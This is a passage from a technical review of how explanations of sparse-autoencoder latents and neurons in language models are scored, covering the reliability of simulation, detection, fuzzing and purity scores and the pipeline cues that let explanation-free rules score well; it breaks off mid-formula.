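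Parkhamchuk and Payne take the human experts' low scores as weak evidence that the latents themselves are hard to describe. The "so far" example suggests at least as strongly that the scorer is at fault. The sample is small, and the researchers who considered the human explanations better had set the criteria for them. Still, better evidence about a latent cannot raise its score if the scorer handles a short, incomplete description more reliably than a full one.

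### Interpretable latents in an untrained network

One reply to the random-network results is that they concern learning, not interpretability, because a latent that fires on "papers" is interpretable whether or not the network was trained. Heap and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that a random network performs a simple computation, such as preserving the sparse structure of its input, and that an autoencoder may describe that computation faithfully. They also leave open the possibility that autoencoders find more in trained models.

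The reply holds for individual latents. If an explanation predicts a latent's activations on varied text, it is not wrong just because a random network has similar latents. The reply also holds for the narrow claim that a dictionary's latents are easier to describe than neurons.

This reply fails when researchers use the average score as evidence about what a network has learned. In Anthropic's simulation test, the shuffled model's latents had a higher median score than the trained model's latents, which scored higher than the trained model's neurons. A unit that outscores neurons therefore doesn't necessarily reflect learned computation. The reply also doesn't justify rankings of dictionary designs, because a design can score higher by having more token-level latents without describing anything else better.

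Other measures may still tell trained and random networks apart. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language may be different because its concepts already appear sparsely in the input, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not. They recommend routinely comparing language models with randomised networks and measuring how abstract the latents are. Comparing trained and random networks separately at each level of token concentration would combine the two and show whether the trained network has more high-scoring latents that respond to many different tokens.

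## A measurement of how much the pipeline moves the score

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much the scores of the same latents change when researchers use a different corpus, different passages, another explainer or another wording of the explanation. Individual latents' scores often changed so much that the ten best latents in one run were almost entirely different from the ten best in the next. They conclude that score differences between papers may reflect the pipeline rather than the autoencoder design. Their results support this, but give much less reason to doubt comparisons of designs within one pipeline.

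### The experiments

The team studied layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 16 of Apertus-8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland. Each model had a standard ReLU autoencoder, a BatchTopK one and a Matryoshka one. Most experiments used only the BatchTopK autoencoder and changed one other thing.

| What changed | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia, GitHub code |
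| Draw | Five random sets of ten passages per latent |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini |
| Wording | The original explanation and three paraphrases |
| Architecture | ReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka |

Each draw used ten of the 100 passages that activate the latent most, and produced a new explanation and new scores. Weak activations therefore played little part, whereas Anthropic's test covered the whole activation range.

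Gemini Flash scored every explanation, so the experiments do not show how much the choice of scorer matters. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 largely agreed, but less closely related scorers might agree less.

Three of the four scores were simulation, detection and fuzzing. The fourth, purity, comes from a set of tests that Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, proposed for finding out why an explanation fails. A language model rates how clearly each passage expresses the explained concept, and the researchers discard the unclear cases. They then rank the remaining passages by the unit's activation and compute the average precision,

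$$\mathrm{AP}=\sum_j (r_j-r_{j-1})\,p_j ,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the top $j$ passages that express the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of all concept passages found among them. If the concept is in the first and third of four passages, the score is ½(1 + 2/3) ≈ 0.83. If it is in the first two, the score is 1. Purity is low when unrelated passages activate the unit as strongly as the concept does.

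### The reliability of one latent's score

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. At 1, every latent gets the same score each time. At 0, a latent's score in one draw gives no information about its score in the next. For $k$ draws, the usual estimate is

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\mathrm{MS}_B-\mathrm{MS}_W}{\mathrm{MS}_B+(k-1)\,\mathrm{MS}_W},$$

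where $\mathrm{MS}_B$ is $k$ times the variance of the latents' average scores, and $\mathrm{MS}_W$ is the typical variance of one latent's scores around its own average.

On Pythia-160M, the intraclass correlation (ICC) when the passages were redrawn was −0.02 for simulation, 0.18 for detection and 0.35 for fuzzing. Purity also had a negative ICC. Van der Ben and colleagues treat anything below 0.5 as poor, so all four scores count as poor.

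Fuzzing had the highest ICC of the four under redraws, although they call it unreliable under every kind of variation. It did worst when only the wording changed. With paraphrases by Gemini Flash, the ICC was 0.86 for simulation, 0.82 for detection, 0.65 for purity and 0.24 for fuzzing. The fuzzing scores were close to chance, averaging between 0.53 and 0.57 on Pythia-160M. EleutherAI's transcoder study reported a fuzzing accuracy of 74.6% for autoencoder latents in the same model. A test with scores near chance will look unreliable, so this result may not apply to fuzzing tests that work better.

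The ICC for simulation is negative because this version of the ICC counts a shift shared by all latents as noise, and the published averages show that such a shift occurred. Suppose that latent A scores 0.9 and then 0.5 in two draws, while latent B scores 0.7 and then 0.3. A scores 0.2 higher than B in both draws, but $\mathrm{MS}_B$ is 0.04 and $\mathrm{MS}_W$ is 0.08, so the ICC is −0.33.

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
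|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.611 | 0.604 |
| Second | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.617 | 0.599 |
| Third | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.629 | 0.600 |
| Fourth | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.618 | 0.603 |
| Fifth | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.616 | 0.601 |

Chance differences in the passages chosen for each latent cannot explain these simulation averages. With roughly 240 latents, they would move the Pythia average by only a few hundredths. The two models' averages also rise and fall together, even though their latents are unrelated. Something tied to each draw must have affected nearly all latents in the same way. One possibility is that a random seed put the test passages in the same order for every latent, but the published numbers are not enough to determine the cause.

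Van der Ben and colleagues describe a latent for algebraic equations that received nearly the same explanation in all five draws. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. They infer that the test passages, not the explanations, caused the instability. However, in four of the five draws, the latent's simulation score was within 0.1 of the average for all latents, so most of its movement followed the shift shared across latents.

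With the shift removed, the simulation score's ICC is still only about 0.12, according to a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations. Part of the remaining noise may come from using too few numbers in each test. The printed simulation prompt asks for one number per passage, although the paper describes predictions for every token, and a correlation over about 20 numbers is much noisier than one over hundreds.

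### Whether the same latents come out on top

A researcher who wants examples of interpretable latents might take the ten with the highest scores. To test whether another run would pick the same ones, van der Ben and colleagues compared the top $k$ latents, $A$ and $B$, from two runs. Their Jaccard index is the number of latents in both lists divided by the number in either, and the lift compares this with the value expected from random lists:

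$$\text{lift}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}\bigg/\frac{k}{2N-k} ,$$

where $N$ is the number of latents scored. A lift of 1 means that the lists overlap no more than random ones. The table gives the average lift for top-ten lists on Pythia-160M.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.68 | 4.34 | 2.81 | 3.85 |
| Draw | 0.82 | 2.09 | 6.19 | 1.68 |
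| Explainer | 12.15 | 2.56 | 8.58 | 20.83 |
| Wording | 28.22 | 42.87 | 9.25 | 42.87 |

A lift of 42.87 means the lists share nine of their ten latents, and the lift of 2.09 for detection under redraws means they share slightly less than one in ten. For simulation, the lists overlapped no more than random ones when either the draw or the corpus changed. A shift shared by all latents does not change their order, so this result avoids the problem with the ICC.

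Ties make the detection lists look somewhat better or worse than they should. Each test uses ten activating and ten silent passages with yes-or-no answers, so scores move in steps of 0.05. Most latents scored between 0.5 and 0.7 under redraws, so dozens must have had the same score, and the way the program broke ties determined which of them made the top ten. Using more passages would reduce both the ties and the noise.

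The corpus also affects which latents researchers can score. Of the latents sampled from the Pythia autoencoder, 258 had at least one activating passage in the Pile, but only 215 had one in Wikipedia. Requiring ten such passages cut these numbers to 143 and 131.

### Dividing up the variance

To compare the sources of variation, the team modelled each score as a sum of separate random contributions:

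$$s=\mu+\alpha_{\text{latent}}+\beta_{\text{corpus}}+\gamma_{\text{draw}}+\delta_{\text{explainer}}+\epsilon_{\text{architecture}} ,$$

with wording as a further source in the results. A statistical method called restricted maximum likelihood estimates the variance of each contribution. The table gives the shares as percentages.

| Model and score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Architecture |
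|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia, purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Apertus, purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

In another of the paper's estimates, draws account for 59% of the variance in simulation scores and architecture for under 7%. In both estimates, pipeline choices together account for far more of the variance than the autoencoder's design.

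The percentages in each row add up to about 100, so the total excludes differences between latents. The shares also depend on how widely the team varied each factor. Source code is very different from the Pile, so comparing two collections of web text would probably have given the corpus a smaller share. The team describes the estimates as approximate because it did not test every combination of conditions.

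The shares also do not measure how much a dictionary's average score moves. For detection on Pythia-160M, averages ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across corpora, from 0.611 to 0.629 across draws and from 0.657 to 0.678 across architectures. Architectures differed by about as much as draws did, although the table attributes 20% of the variance to draws and 1% to architecture. This is probably because a change of draw can raise one latent's score and lower another's, and both changes add to the variance even if they cancel out in the average. Different autoencoders have different latents, so a change of architecture can add to the variance only through the overall average.

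### Averages over many latents

An unreliable score for each latent is compatible with a repeatable average. In the detection test on Pythia-160M, scores had a standard deviation of about 0.056 within a draw. With an ICC of 0.18, the part due to noise is

$$0.056\times\sqrt{1-0.18}\approx 0.051 .$$

If the noise is independent across latents, averaging over 1,000 of them shrinks it to 0.051/√1000 ≈ 0.0016. This is close to the 0.002 variation that Chanin found when SAEBench rescored the same 1,000 latents. Averaging cannot remove a shift that affects all latents together, which is why the simulation averages ranged so widely between draws.

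Researchers who need scores for individual latents can average over repeated draws instead. If one draw has a reliability of $\rho$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over $m$ draws:

$$\rho_m=\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho} .$$

For detection, ten draws would raise the ICC from 0.18 to 1.8/2.62 ≈ 0.69. It would take five draws to pass 0.5 and 14 to pass 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

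The formula assumes that each latent has a fixed true score and that the noise is independent across draws and equally large in each. Ten draws of ten passages from the same pool of 100 would overlap, so the real gain would probably be smaller. If the single-draw ICC is zero, the formula gives zero for any number of draws, so it predicts no improvement for simulation as van der Ben and colleagues ran it. More draws also cannot correct a bias that is the same in every draw, such as the advantage of token-level latents.

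### Which comparisons this undermines

The results most undermine the practice of picking out individual latents by score. A latent that ranks in the top ten after one draw usually drops out after the next, so some of the latents in a showcase of high scorers are there by luck. Filtering a dictionary by score has the same problem, especially when many latents lie close to the cut-off.

A comparison of two designs within one pipeline is more reliable. If both designs are scored with the same corpus, explainer, scorer and number of passages, a shift that affects all latents equally cancels out. The noise in individual scores largely averages out if researchers score enough latents. However, van der Ben and colleagues compared architectures under a single set of conditions, so it is unknown whether another corpus or explainer would change which design scores higher.

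The choice of score did change which design ranked first. On Pythia-160M, the standard autoencoder had the highest average simulation score, at 0.756, and Matryoshka had the lowest, at 0.602, but Matryoshka came first on detection. On Apertus-8B, BatchTopK came last on simulation but first on detection, averaging 0.700 against about 0.62 for the other two. Van der Ben and colleagues call the differences between designs small and inconsistent. The differences are inconsistent, but BatchTopK's detection lead on Apertus-8B is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is not small.

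Comparisons between papers are much less reliable, because the papers' pipelines usually differ in several ways at once. Even within this study, the BatchTopK autoencoder for Apertus-8B averaged about 0.70 on detection in the corpus, wording and architecture experiments, but 0.617 in the explainer experiment. As far as the paper describes the settings, Gemini Flash wrote and scored the explanations on the Pile each time. The explainer experiment may have used a stricter rule for including latents, since scores based on only one or two activating passages tend to be extreme. Whatever the cause, the gap is as large as the one between designs.

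### Scores that separate different failures

Purity is one of four scores in *FADE*, which Puri and colleagues designed to distinguish a bad explanation from a unit that has no simple meaning.

- **Clarity** compares the unit's activations on new passages that a language model writes from the explanation with its activations on random text.
- **Responsiveness** compares its activations on natural passages that express the concept with those on passages that do not.
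- **Purity** measures whether the strongest activations are confined to the concept.
- **Faithfulness** measures whether changing the unit's activation makes the model write about the concept more often.

Clarity and responsiveness both use $|2\,\mathrm{AUC}-1|$, so 0 means chance and 1 means perfect separation. Because of the absolute value, a neuron that encodes a concept with negative activations can also score high.

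The combination of scores helps show why an explanation falls short. One unit responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation was just "belt". Clarity was low because most sentences written about belts did not activate the unit. Responsiveness and purity were high because the natural passages that activated it did contain the word. Another unit's explanation captured its main concept, but low purity showed that the unit also responded strongly to other things. A better explanation would solve the first unit's problem, while the second unit's explanation would have to list several meanings.

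Puri and colleagues scored 1,000 randomly chosen units from each of several groups in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with GPT-4o mini as the rater. In the table, "Neuronpedia" refers to explanations already available on that site, and the other rows use the team's own explanations.

| Units and explanations | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
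| 16,000-latent dictionary | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 65,000-latent dictionary | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 16,000 latents, Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 65,000 latents, Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

Latents have higher purity than neurons, which fits the claim that they are less polysemantic, but lower clarity. Puri and colleagues suggest that latents need more precise explanations, and found a cluster of latents whose explanations were close to the right concept but too vague to generate activating text. The faithfulness scores for neurons and latents are not directly comparable, because the team multiplied a neuron's existing activations, which may be small, but set a latent's activation relative to the largest value it had reached.

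SAEBench's autointerp scores rose with dictionary width, but in this table the wider dictionary scored lower in every column. An approximate explanation can often score well in SAEBench because the silent passages are random, while clarity requires an explanation specific enough to produce the activation. The source of the explanations mattered at least as much as width. With the larger dictionary, switching from Neuronpedia's explanations to the team's own raised clarity by 0.17, while the two dictionaries differed in clarity by 0.11.

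Changes to the explainer's prompt had smaller effects. For the 16,000-latent dictionary, increasing the number of worked examples from none to 20 raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61. Increasing the number of activating passages from 5 to 50 raised it from 0.56 to 0.60. The choice of explainer could matter much more. Replacing GPT-4o with the far smaller Llama 3.2 1B lowered clarity from 0.61 to 0.39.

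Puri and colleagues took neuron explanations from an earlier study of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and compared the 10% with the highest simulation scores against the whole sample. The top 10% were only marginally better on clarity and responsiveness, and they were worse on purity. Selecting by simulation score would therefore have been slightly worse than random selection for finding neurons with one meaning.

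### Stable scores that miss errors

Van der Ben and colleagues consider detection the most stable of their four scores overall. But a score can be stable because it hardly responds to mistakes. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* checks for this with two tests. One removes half of the concept's labels at random to mimic an explanation that is too narrow, and the other adds labels to mimic one that is too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both tests.

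AUC, the formula behind this detection score, failed. Suppose a unit fires on 1% of passages, and its explanation covers all of them plus an equal number of others. Half of what the explanation covers is wrong, so the F1 score drops from 1 to 0.67. AUC drops only to 0.995, because the mistakes are a tiny share of the passages where the unit doesn't fire. Pearson correlation and the area under the precision–recall curve, which is closely related to purity's average precision, both passed. The two scores that changed most under redraws therefore use formulas that are better at detecting overly broad explanations.

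The rule for calling a latent interpretable also matters. In their study of a protein model, Jedryszek and Crook set a deliberately strict threshold, an intruder-test accuracy of at least 0.5. Their code also stores a weaker criterion, accuracy significantly above the chance level of 0.2, which 61 of 141 latents met. The choice of sample mattered too. Stability was linked to interpretability in a broader sample but not among frequently firing latents, and the link arose partly because latents for single amino acids are stable and interpretable by construction.

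### A stability check and a reporting checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that, before reaching conclusions, researchers repeat part of their evaluation with one factor changed and compute the ICC and the top-$k$ lift. They prefer changing the draw because it takes the fewest resources. They treat an ICC below 0.5 or a lift below 2 as a warning. Comparing the explanations is no substitute, because explanations from different draws were very similar even when their scores were not. The team presents the thresholds as a minimum for reliable comparison, not a guarantee that the score is valid.

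The threshold for lift is lenient. With 240 latents and top-ten lists, sharing a single latent gives a lift of about 2.5, so two lists can pass even if nine of their ten entries differ. The ICC threshold is too strict for comparing designs. Detection fails it at 0.18, but its averages were steady enough to compare designs whose scores differ by several hundredths. The spread of each dictionary's average over repeated runs would be more useful than the ICC for such comparisons.

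The accompanying checklist asks papers to report:

- the name, size and domain of the corpus
- the number of activating passages and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability

The list omits the scorer, which van der Ben and colleagues did not vary, and how researchers choose the silent passages. It should include both, because a scorer's size affects the scores and random silent passages let vague explanations pass. Papers should also state how often a latent must fire to be included, because this determines which latents the average describes.

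## Rules that score well without reading the explanation

Averaging over more latents or more draws cannot help if the test items reveal the right answers. Chen tested for this problem in October 2026 by scoring explanation-free rules, which answer an item using only cues from how the pipeline built it. These cues include a token's position, the marks in a fuzzing item and which passage a token belongs to. The rules cannot use the explanation or the words. In stored results from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of latents, simple rules of this kind scored higher than the language models that had read the explanations. Chen did not find that the cues change which latents score highest, though the test could have missed a moderate effect.

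### Passages cropped around the peak

Suppose that a latent fires on words for harbours and that this is one of its activating passages:

> After the storm passed , boats left the **harbour** and sailed north toward the outer islands again

If each word and the comma count as one token, the passage has 17 tokens, and "harbour" is the ninth. It is in the middle because the pipeline finds the strongest activation and keeps eight tokens on either side. In fuzzing, the scorer gets this passage with "harbour" marked, along with passages that don't activate the latent and have marks on arbitrary tokens, such as the third, sixth, twelfth and fifteenth. Someone who knows how the pipeline works can answer "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked and "no" otherwise, without knowing what the latent responds to.

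Chen applied this rule to 500 randomly chosen latents from an autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia had stored 1,001 fuzzing runs for them, each with 20 activating passages and five silent ones. The peak was on the centre token in 91.3% of the activating passages. The rule's balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.864 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.812. The rule scored higher than each model on most latents.

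The 0.979 depends on reconstructed marks, because the stored runs contain the text, the activations and the scorer's answers but not the marks. Chen rebuilt them from the current code of Neuronpedia's scoring software and had to infer which version had produced the runs. The stored activations determine the marks on activating passages. The marks on silent passages depend on a random seed, which the code resets each time, so they fall on the same positions in every silent passage of a run.

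If the marks on silent passages fell at random instead, the rule would score 0.880. These passages have 3.6 marks on average, so random marks would include the centre token about 3.6/17 = 21% of the time, and the rule would then wrongly answer "yes". The rule would still average higher than the language models, but it would beat them on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could be chance.

Cropping also makes simulation easier. Take a simulator that predicts 1 on the centre token and 0 on every other token. Its correlation with the true activations is

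$$r=\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_o)\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}}{\sigma_a},$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_o$ are the latent's average activations on centre tokens and other tokens, $\pi$ is the share of tokens that are in the centre, and $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of all the activations. If a latent fires equally strongly on the centre token of 20 passages and nowhere else, and five more passages are silent, $r$ is 0.89. Real latents also fire on neighbouring tokens and vary in strength, but the average over the 500 latents was still 0.73.

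### The number and position of marks

In an activating passage, the software marks only the tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the peak, but in a silent passage it marks as many tokens as have any activation in the average activating passage, rounded up. If a latent has activations of 10, 2 and 1 on three tokens in every activating passage, the software marks one token in each activating passage and three in each silent passage.

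Activating passages in the GPT-2 runs had 1.9 marks on average, and silent ones had 3.6. A rule that answers "no" when a passage has exactly the number of marks used for silent passages, and "yes" otherwise, scored 0.969. This is firmer evidence than the centre rule's result, because the number of marks does not depend on the inferred seed. According to *eleuther_fuzz*, Neuronpedia's page on the score, silent passages have random tokens marked in the same proportion as activating ones. Chen's reconstruction suggests that the proportions differed in the stored runs.

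Longer passages in which the peak can fall anywhere remove the position cue but not the cue from the marks. On the 127-token passages in Neuronpedia's newer runs for Gemma 2 2B, the centre rule scored only 0.552. The rule based on the number of marks scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models, though this comparison covers only 27 runs for 12 latents.

Chen also built test items with the current version of Delphi, EleutherAI's software. By default, this version no longer puts the peak in a fixed position, but it always marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in a silent passage. That token is marked in only 4.3% of activating passages, so answering "yes" unless it is marked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.978. Delphi also resets the same seed before drawing the explainer's passages and the test passages, so ten of each latent's 50 activating test passages had also gone to the explainer.

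### How much the marks alone can reveal

The best possible score for a rule that uses only the marks depends on how differently the pipeline marks the two kinds of passage. Let $s$ be whatever the rule uses, such as the number of marks, and let $p_+(s)$ and $p_-(s)$ be its probabilities in activating and silent passages. If the rule answers "yes" with probability $g(s)$, its balanced accuracy is

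$$\mathrm{BA}=\tfrac12\Big(\sum_s g(s)\,p_+(s)+1-\sum_s g(s)\,p_-(s)\Big)=\tfrac12\Big(1+\sum_s g(s)\,[p_+(s)-p_-(s)]\Big).$$

The last sum is largest if the rule always answers "yes" where $p_+(s)$ is greater than $p_-(s)$ and never elsewhere. It then adds up all the positive differences. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the positive and negative differences have the same total size, and each is half of the total absolute difference. Hence

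$$\mathrm{BA}\le\tfrac12(1+\mathrm{TV}),\qquad \mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_s|p_+(s)-p_-(s)| .$$

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. In Delphi, the probability of a mark on the 25th token is 0.043 for activating passages and 1 for silent ones. TV is therefore 0.957, so no rule that uses only this mark can score above about 0.98.

If activating and silent passages have the same distribution of marks, every rule that uses only the marks scores 0.5 on average. Matching just the average number of marks is not enough. If activating passages have one mark half the time and three otherwise, while silent passages always have two, the averages are equal but a rule can get every answer right by counting marks. Chen suggests copying the marks for each silent passage from a random activating passage of the same latent and length, but has not built or tested such items.

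### Passage order and the two parts of a correlation

The third cue is the order of passages in OpenAI's released data for GPT-2 XL neurons, which list each neuron's five top-activating passages before the random ones. Chen took 400 neurons and predicted 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 for the rest. This rule's average correlation was 0.227, against 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations, and it beat GPT-4 on 287 neurons. Chen devised the rule after seeing the data, whereas GPT-4 could not have used this cue because it did not see the passage order. The result shows how much credit the score gives for predictions that don't distinguish between tokens in the same passage.

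To measure that credit, write each activation as its passage's average plus a deviation, $a_{st}=\bar a_s+w_{st}$, and do the same for the predictions. The deviations in each passage add up to zero, so the products of deviations and averages cancel. With $n_s$ for the number of tokens in passage $s$, the top of the correlation formula becomes

$$\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})=\sum_{s,t}w_{st}\hat w_{st}+\sum_s n_s(\bar a_s-\bar a)(\bar{\hat a}_s-\bar{\hat a}).$$

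The variances split in the same way. Let $\eta^2$ be the share of the true activations' variance that comes from differences between passage averages, and $\hat\eta^2$ the same share for the predictions. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

$$r=\eta\,\hat\eta\,r_b+\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}\;r_w .$$

The first term is the between-passage part, where $r_b$ is the length-weighted correlation between the passage averages. The second is the within-passage part, where $r_w$ is the correlation between the deviations. In the worked example of lifting machines, 0.56 of the 0.70 simulation score comes from within passages and 0.14 from between them.

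If a prediction is constant within each passage, the second term is zero and $\hat\eta$ is 1, so the score is $r_b\eta$ and cannot exceed $\eta$. For the OpenAI neurons, $\eta$ averaged 0.288. Someone who knew only the average activation of each passage could therefore have scored well above GPT-4.

A scorer may earn the between-passage part of its score legitimately, by using the explanation to recognise which passages fit, much as in detection. But that part does not show that the scorer can find the right tokens. For example, Chen ran the same test with Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Jev scored 0.197, 0.037 more than GPT-4, but 0.027 of that lead came from the between-passage part. On rank correlation, Jev had no detectable lead.

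### Natural passages and shuffled explanations

To test whether a scorer can do well without the position cue, Chen cut 64-token passages from web text for 49 of the GPT-2 latents. For most latents, five passages were cut around a point of activation, with the peak at a random position, and five were chosen at random. Predicting activation on the centre token now gave a correlation of 0.003. Even the best single position for all latents, chosen after seeing the results, gave 0.015.

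Jev's average correlation on these passages was 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, where each latent is paired with another latent's explanation. Of the 0.331, 0.285 came from within passages, so Jev was mostly distinguishing between tokens within a passage. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

Paulo and colleagues earlier scored randomly assigned explanations of latents as a control, and *CoSy* (2024) did the same for neurons in vision models. This control shows whether a score depends on the explanation, while an explanation-free rule shows whether the same score is possible without it. Chen counts a score as evidence about the explanation only if it beats the best explanation-free rule and drops to that rule's level or below when the explanations are shuffled.

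This standard is strict. On the cropped Neuronpedia passages, Jev failed the first condition because it scored about 0.48, well below the centre rule's 0.72. But it was clearly using the explanations, since shuffling them removed about 94% of its score. The comparison with the rule shows that a score of 0.48 on those passages is not impressive by itself.

Most of these controls rely on Jev, which TypeSafe released in early access in September 2026. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of models like Jev, notes that Jev's architecture and training data are not public and that repeating a run can change a few of its answers. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) finds that models of this type can follow the name of an answer option rather than its definition, which could distort how Jev uses Chen's ten-level activation scale. But the scale was the same for real and shuffled explanations,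 so this would not explain the large gap between their scores. The Llama result also makes it less likely that the gap is specific to Jev, although two open models of Jev's type scored close to zero on the OpenAI neurons. Chen, the preprint's only author, plans to release the code and saved results on publication, so other researchers cannot yet check the whole analysis.

### Whether scorers use the cues

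The language models would have scored higher on the stored runs if they had always followed the centre cue. Chen also examined the items where the cue pointed to the wrong answer, 16 for each of three models. Eleven were passages that activated the latent but had an unmarked centre, and the models correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. The other five had a marked centre but did not activate the latent, and all three models correctly rejected them. The models therefore rarely followed the cue when it was wrong, but 16 items are too few to rule out a weaker influence.

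It is less clear whether the models used the number of marks. They tended to be more accurate on latents where the rule based on that number also did well (rank correlations of about 0.3). They may have used the extra marks, or latents that fire sharply may be easier for both the models and the rule. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, randomly assigned explanations scored 0.51 on fuzzing, so their scorer was not answering from the marks alone. That control would not detect a scorer that uses the marks only when the explanation seems to fit the passage.

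A model trained on cropped passages can get most of its score without the explanation. Chen trained a small text encoder, with explanations, on the stored passages of 360 latents to predict which tokens each latent fires on. It scored 0.526 on 100 other latents. An identical encoder trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On the natural passages, the first encoder's score fell to 0.193.

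Chen's main test of harm was whether the crop changes the order of latents. Chen decided before the analysis to count the crop as harmful if Jev's scores on the cropped passages correlated more strongly with the centre rule's scores than with Jev's own scores on natural passages. The correlations were 0.51 with the centre rule's scores and 0.73 with Jev's own, so the crop did not meet this criterion. However, when Chen tried the criterion on artificial rankings that mixed the two influences, it detected harm every time only if the crop had a weight of at least 0.7. The test could therefore have missed a smaller reordering, and it covered only 49 latents and one scorer.

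SAEBench avoids these cues almost entirely. Its test passages are 21 tokens long and usually have the peak in the middle, but Karvonen and colleagues show them to the judge without marks, so a rule that relies only on marks can't work. Knowing the peak's position doesn't help either, because the judge is asked about the whole passage.

### Shared and unequal cues in comparisons

Suppose a scorer gets a share $c$ of the items right because of a cue and answers the rest from the explanation with accuracy $q$. Its score is $c+(1-c)q$. If $q$ is 0.8 for one method and 0.7 for another, and the cue settles half the items for both, their scores are 0.90 and 0.85. The cue preserves the order but halves the gap, which makes the difference harder to distinguish from noise. This smaller gap would be the main concern for a study such as *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which compares styles of explanation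 using one version of fuzzing based on Neuronpedia's. Chen did not examine that study's items, so it is unknown whether they contain a cue.

A cue that is stronger for one kind of unit can make its scores higher even when the explanations for both kinds are equally good. Suppose the cue alone gives the correct answer on 20% of the items for neurons and 60% for latents, and the explanation gives an accuracy of 0.7 on the remaining items for both. The scores are then 0.76 for neurons and 0.88 for latents.

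The strength of each cue probably depends on how a unit fires. For example, passages might be 17 tokens long and cropped around the peak, with marks placed at random on the silent ones. If a latent fires on exactly one token in each activating passage, each silent passage also gets one mark. The centre rule then scores ½(1 + 16/17) ≈ 0.97, while counting marks doesn't help. If a neuron is active on eight tokens in each activating passage but only four reach 30% of the peak, activating passages get four marks and silent ones get eight. The centre rule then scores only ½(1 + 9/17) ≈ 0.76, but counting marks classifies every passage correctly. The position cue would therefore raise the latent's score more, and the number of marks would raise the neuron's more. Chen did not compare kinds of unit, so nobody knows how much such differences have affected published results.

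An unequal cue has already affected a comparison of simulation scores. In the early Pythia report, some of the residual-stream dimensions that scored about as well as latents stay high throughout a passage, which gives them a large $\eta$. Reporting the within-passage part, as Chen recommends, would have revealed this.

Chen also recommends publishing the best explanation-free rule's score beside every explanation score. A comparison between neurons and latents would need a separate rule score for each. Subtracting the rule's score from the explanation score would not correct for the cue, because the scorer may not have used the cue. But if the rule does much better on one kind of unit, researchers should rebuild the test passages before they interpret the gap in explanation scores.

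## Optimising directions, explainers and dictionaries for the score

Researchers who use a score to choose between alternatives can also optimise for it. They can search for units that score well, train an explainer to write high-scoring descriptions, or try many dictionary designs and keep the one with the best average. These methods can bring real improvements, but they can also raise the score without making a network easier to understand. So far, there are more arguments that this happens than measurements of it.

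### Searching for explainable directions

OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2 XL included a search for directions in activation space that GPT-4 could explain better than it could explain neurons. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, the search started from a random direction and obtained an explanation and simulated activations for it in the usual way. It then held the simulated activations fixed and adjusted the direction to raise its correlation with them. The cycle then repeated, starting with a new explanation for the adjusted direction.

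A direction that combines neurons can score higher than a single neuron. Suppose neuron A fires at 10 on days of the week and on French words, and neuron B fires at 10 on French words only. If 5% of tokens are days of the week and another 5% are French words, the explanation "days of the week" gives neuron A a score of 0.69. The direction A − B fires only on days of the week, so the same explanation gives it a score of 1.

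With the simulated activations $s$ held fixed, the best direction has a simple formula. Write $\mathbf{a}$ for the layer's neuron activations on a token, $\Sigma$ for their covariance matrix, and $\mathbf{c}$ for the list of covariances between each neuron and $s$. The correlation between $\boldsymbol\theta\cdot\mathbf{a}$ and $s$ is highest when

$$\boldsymbol\theta\propto\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{c},$$

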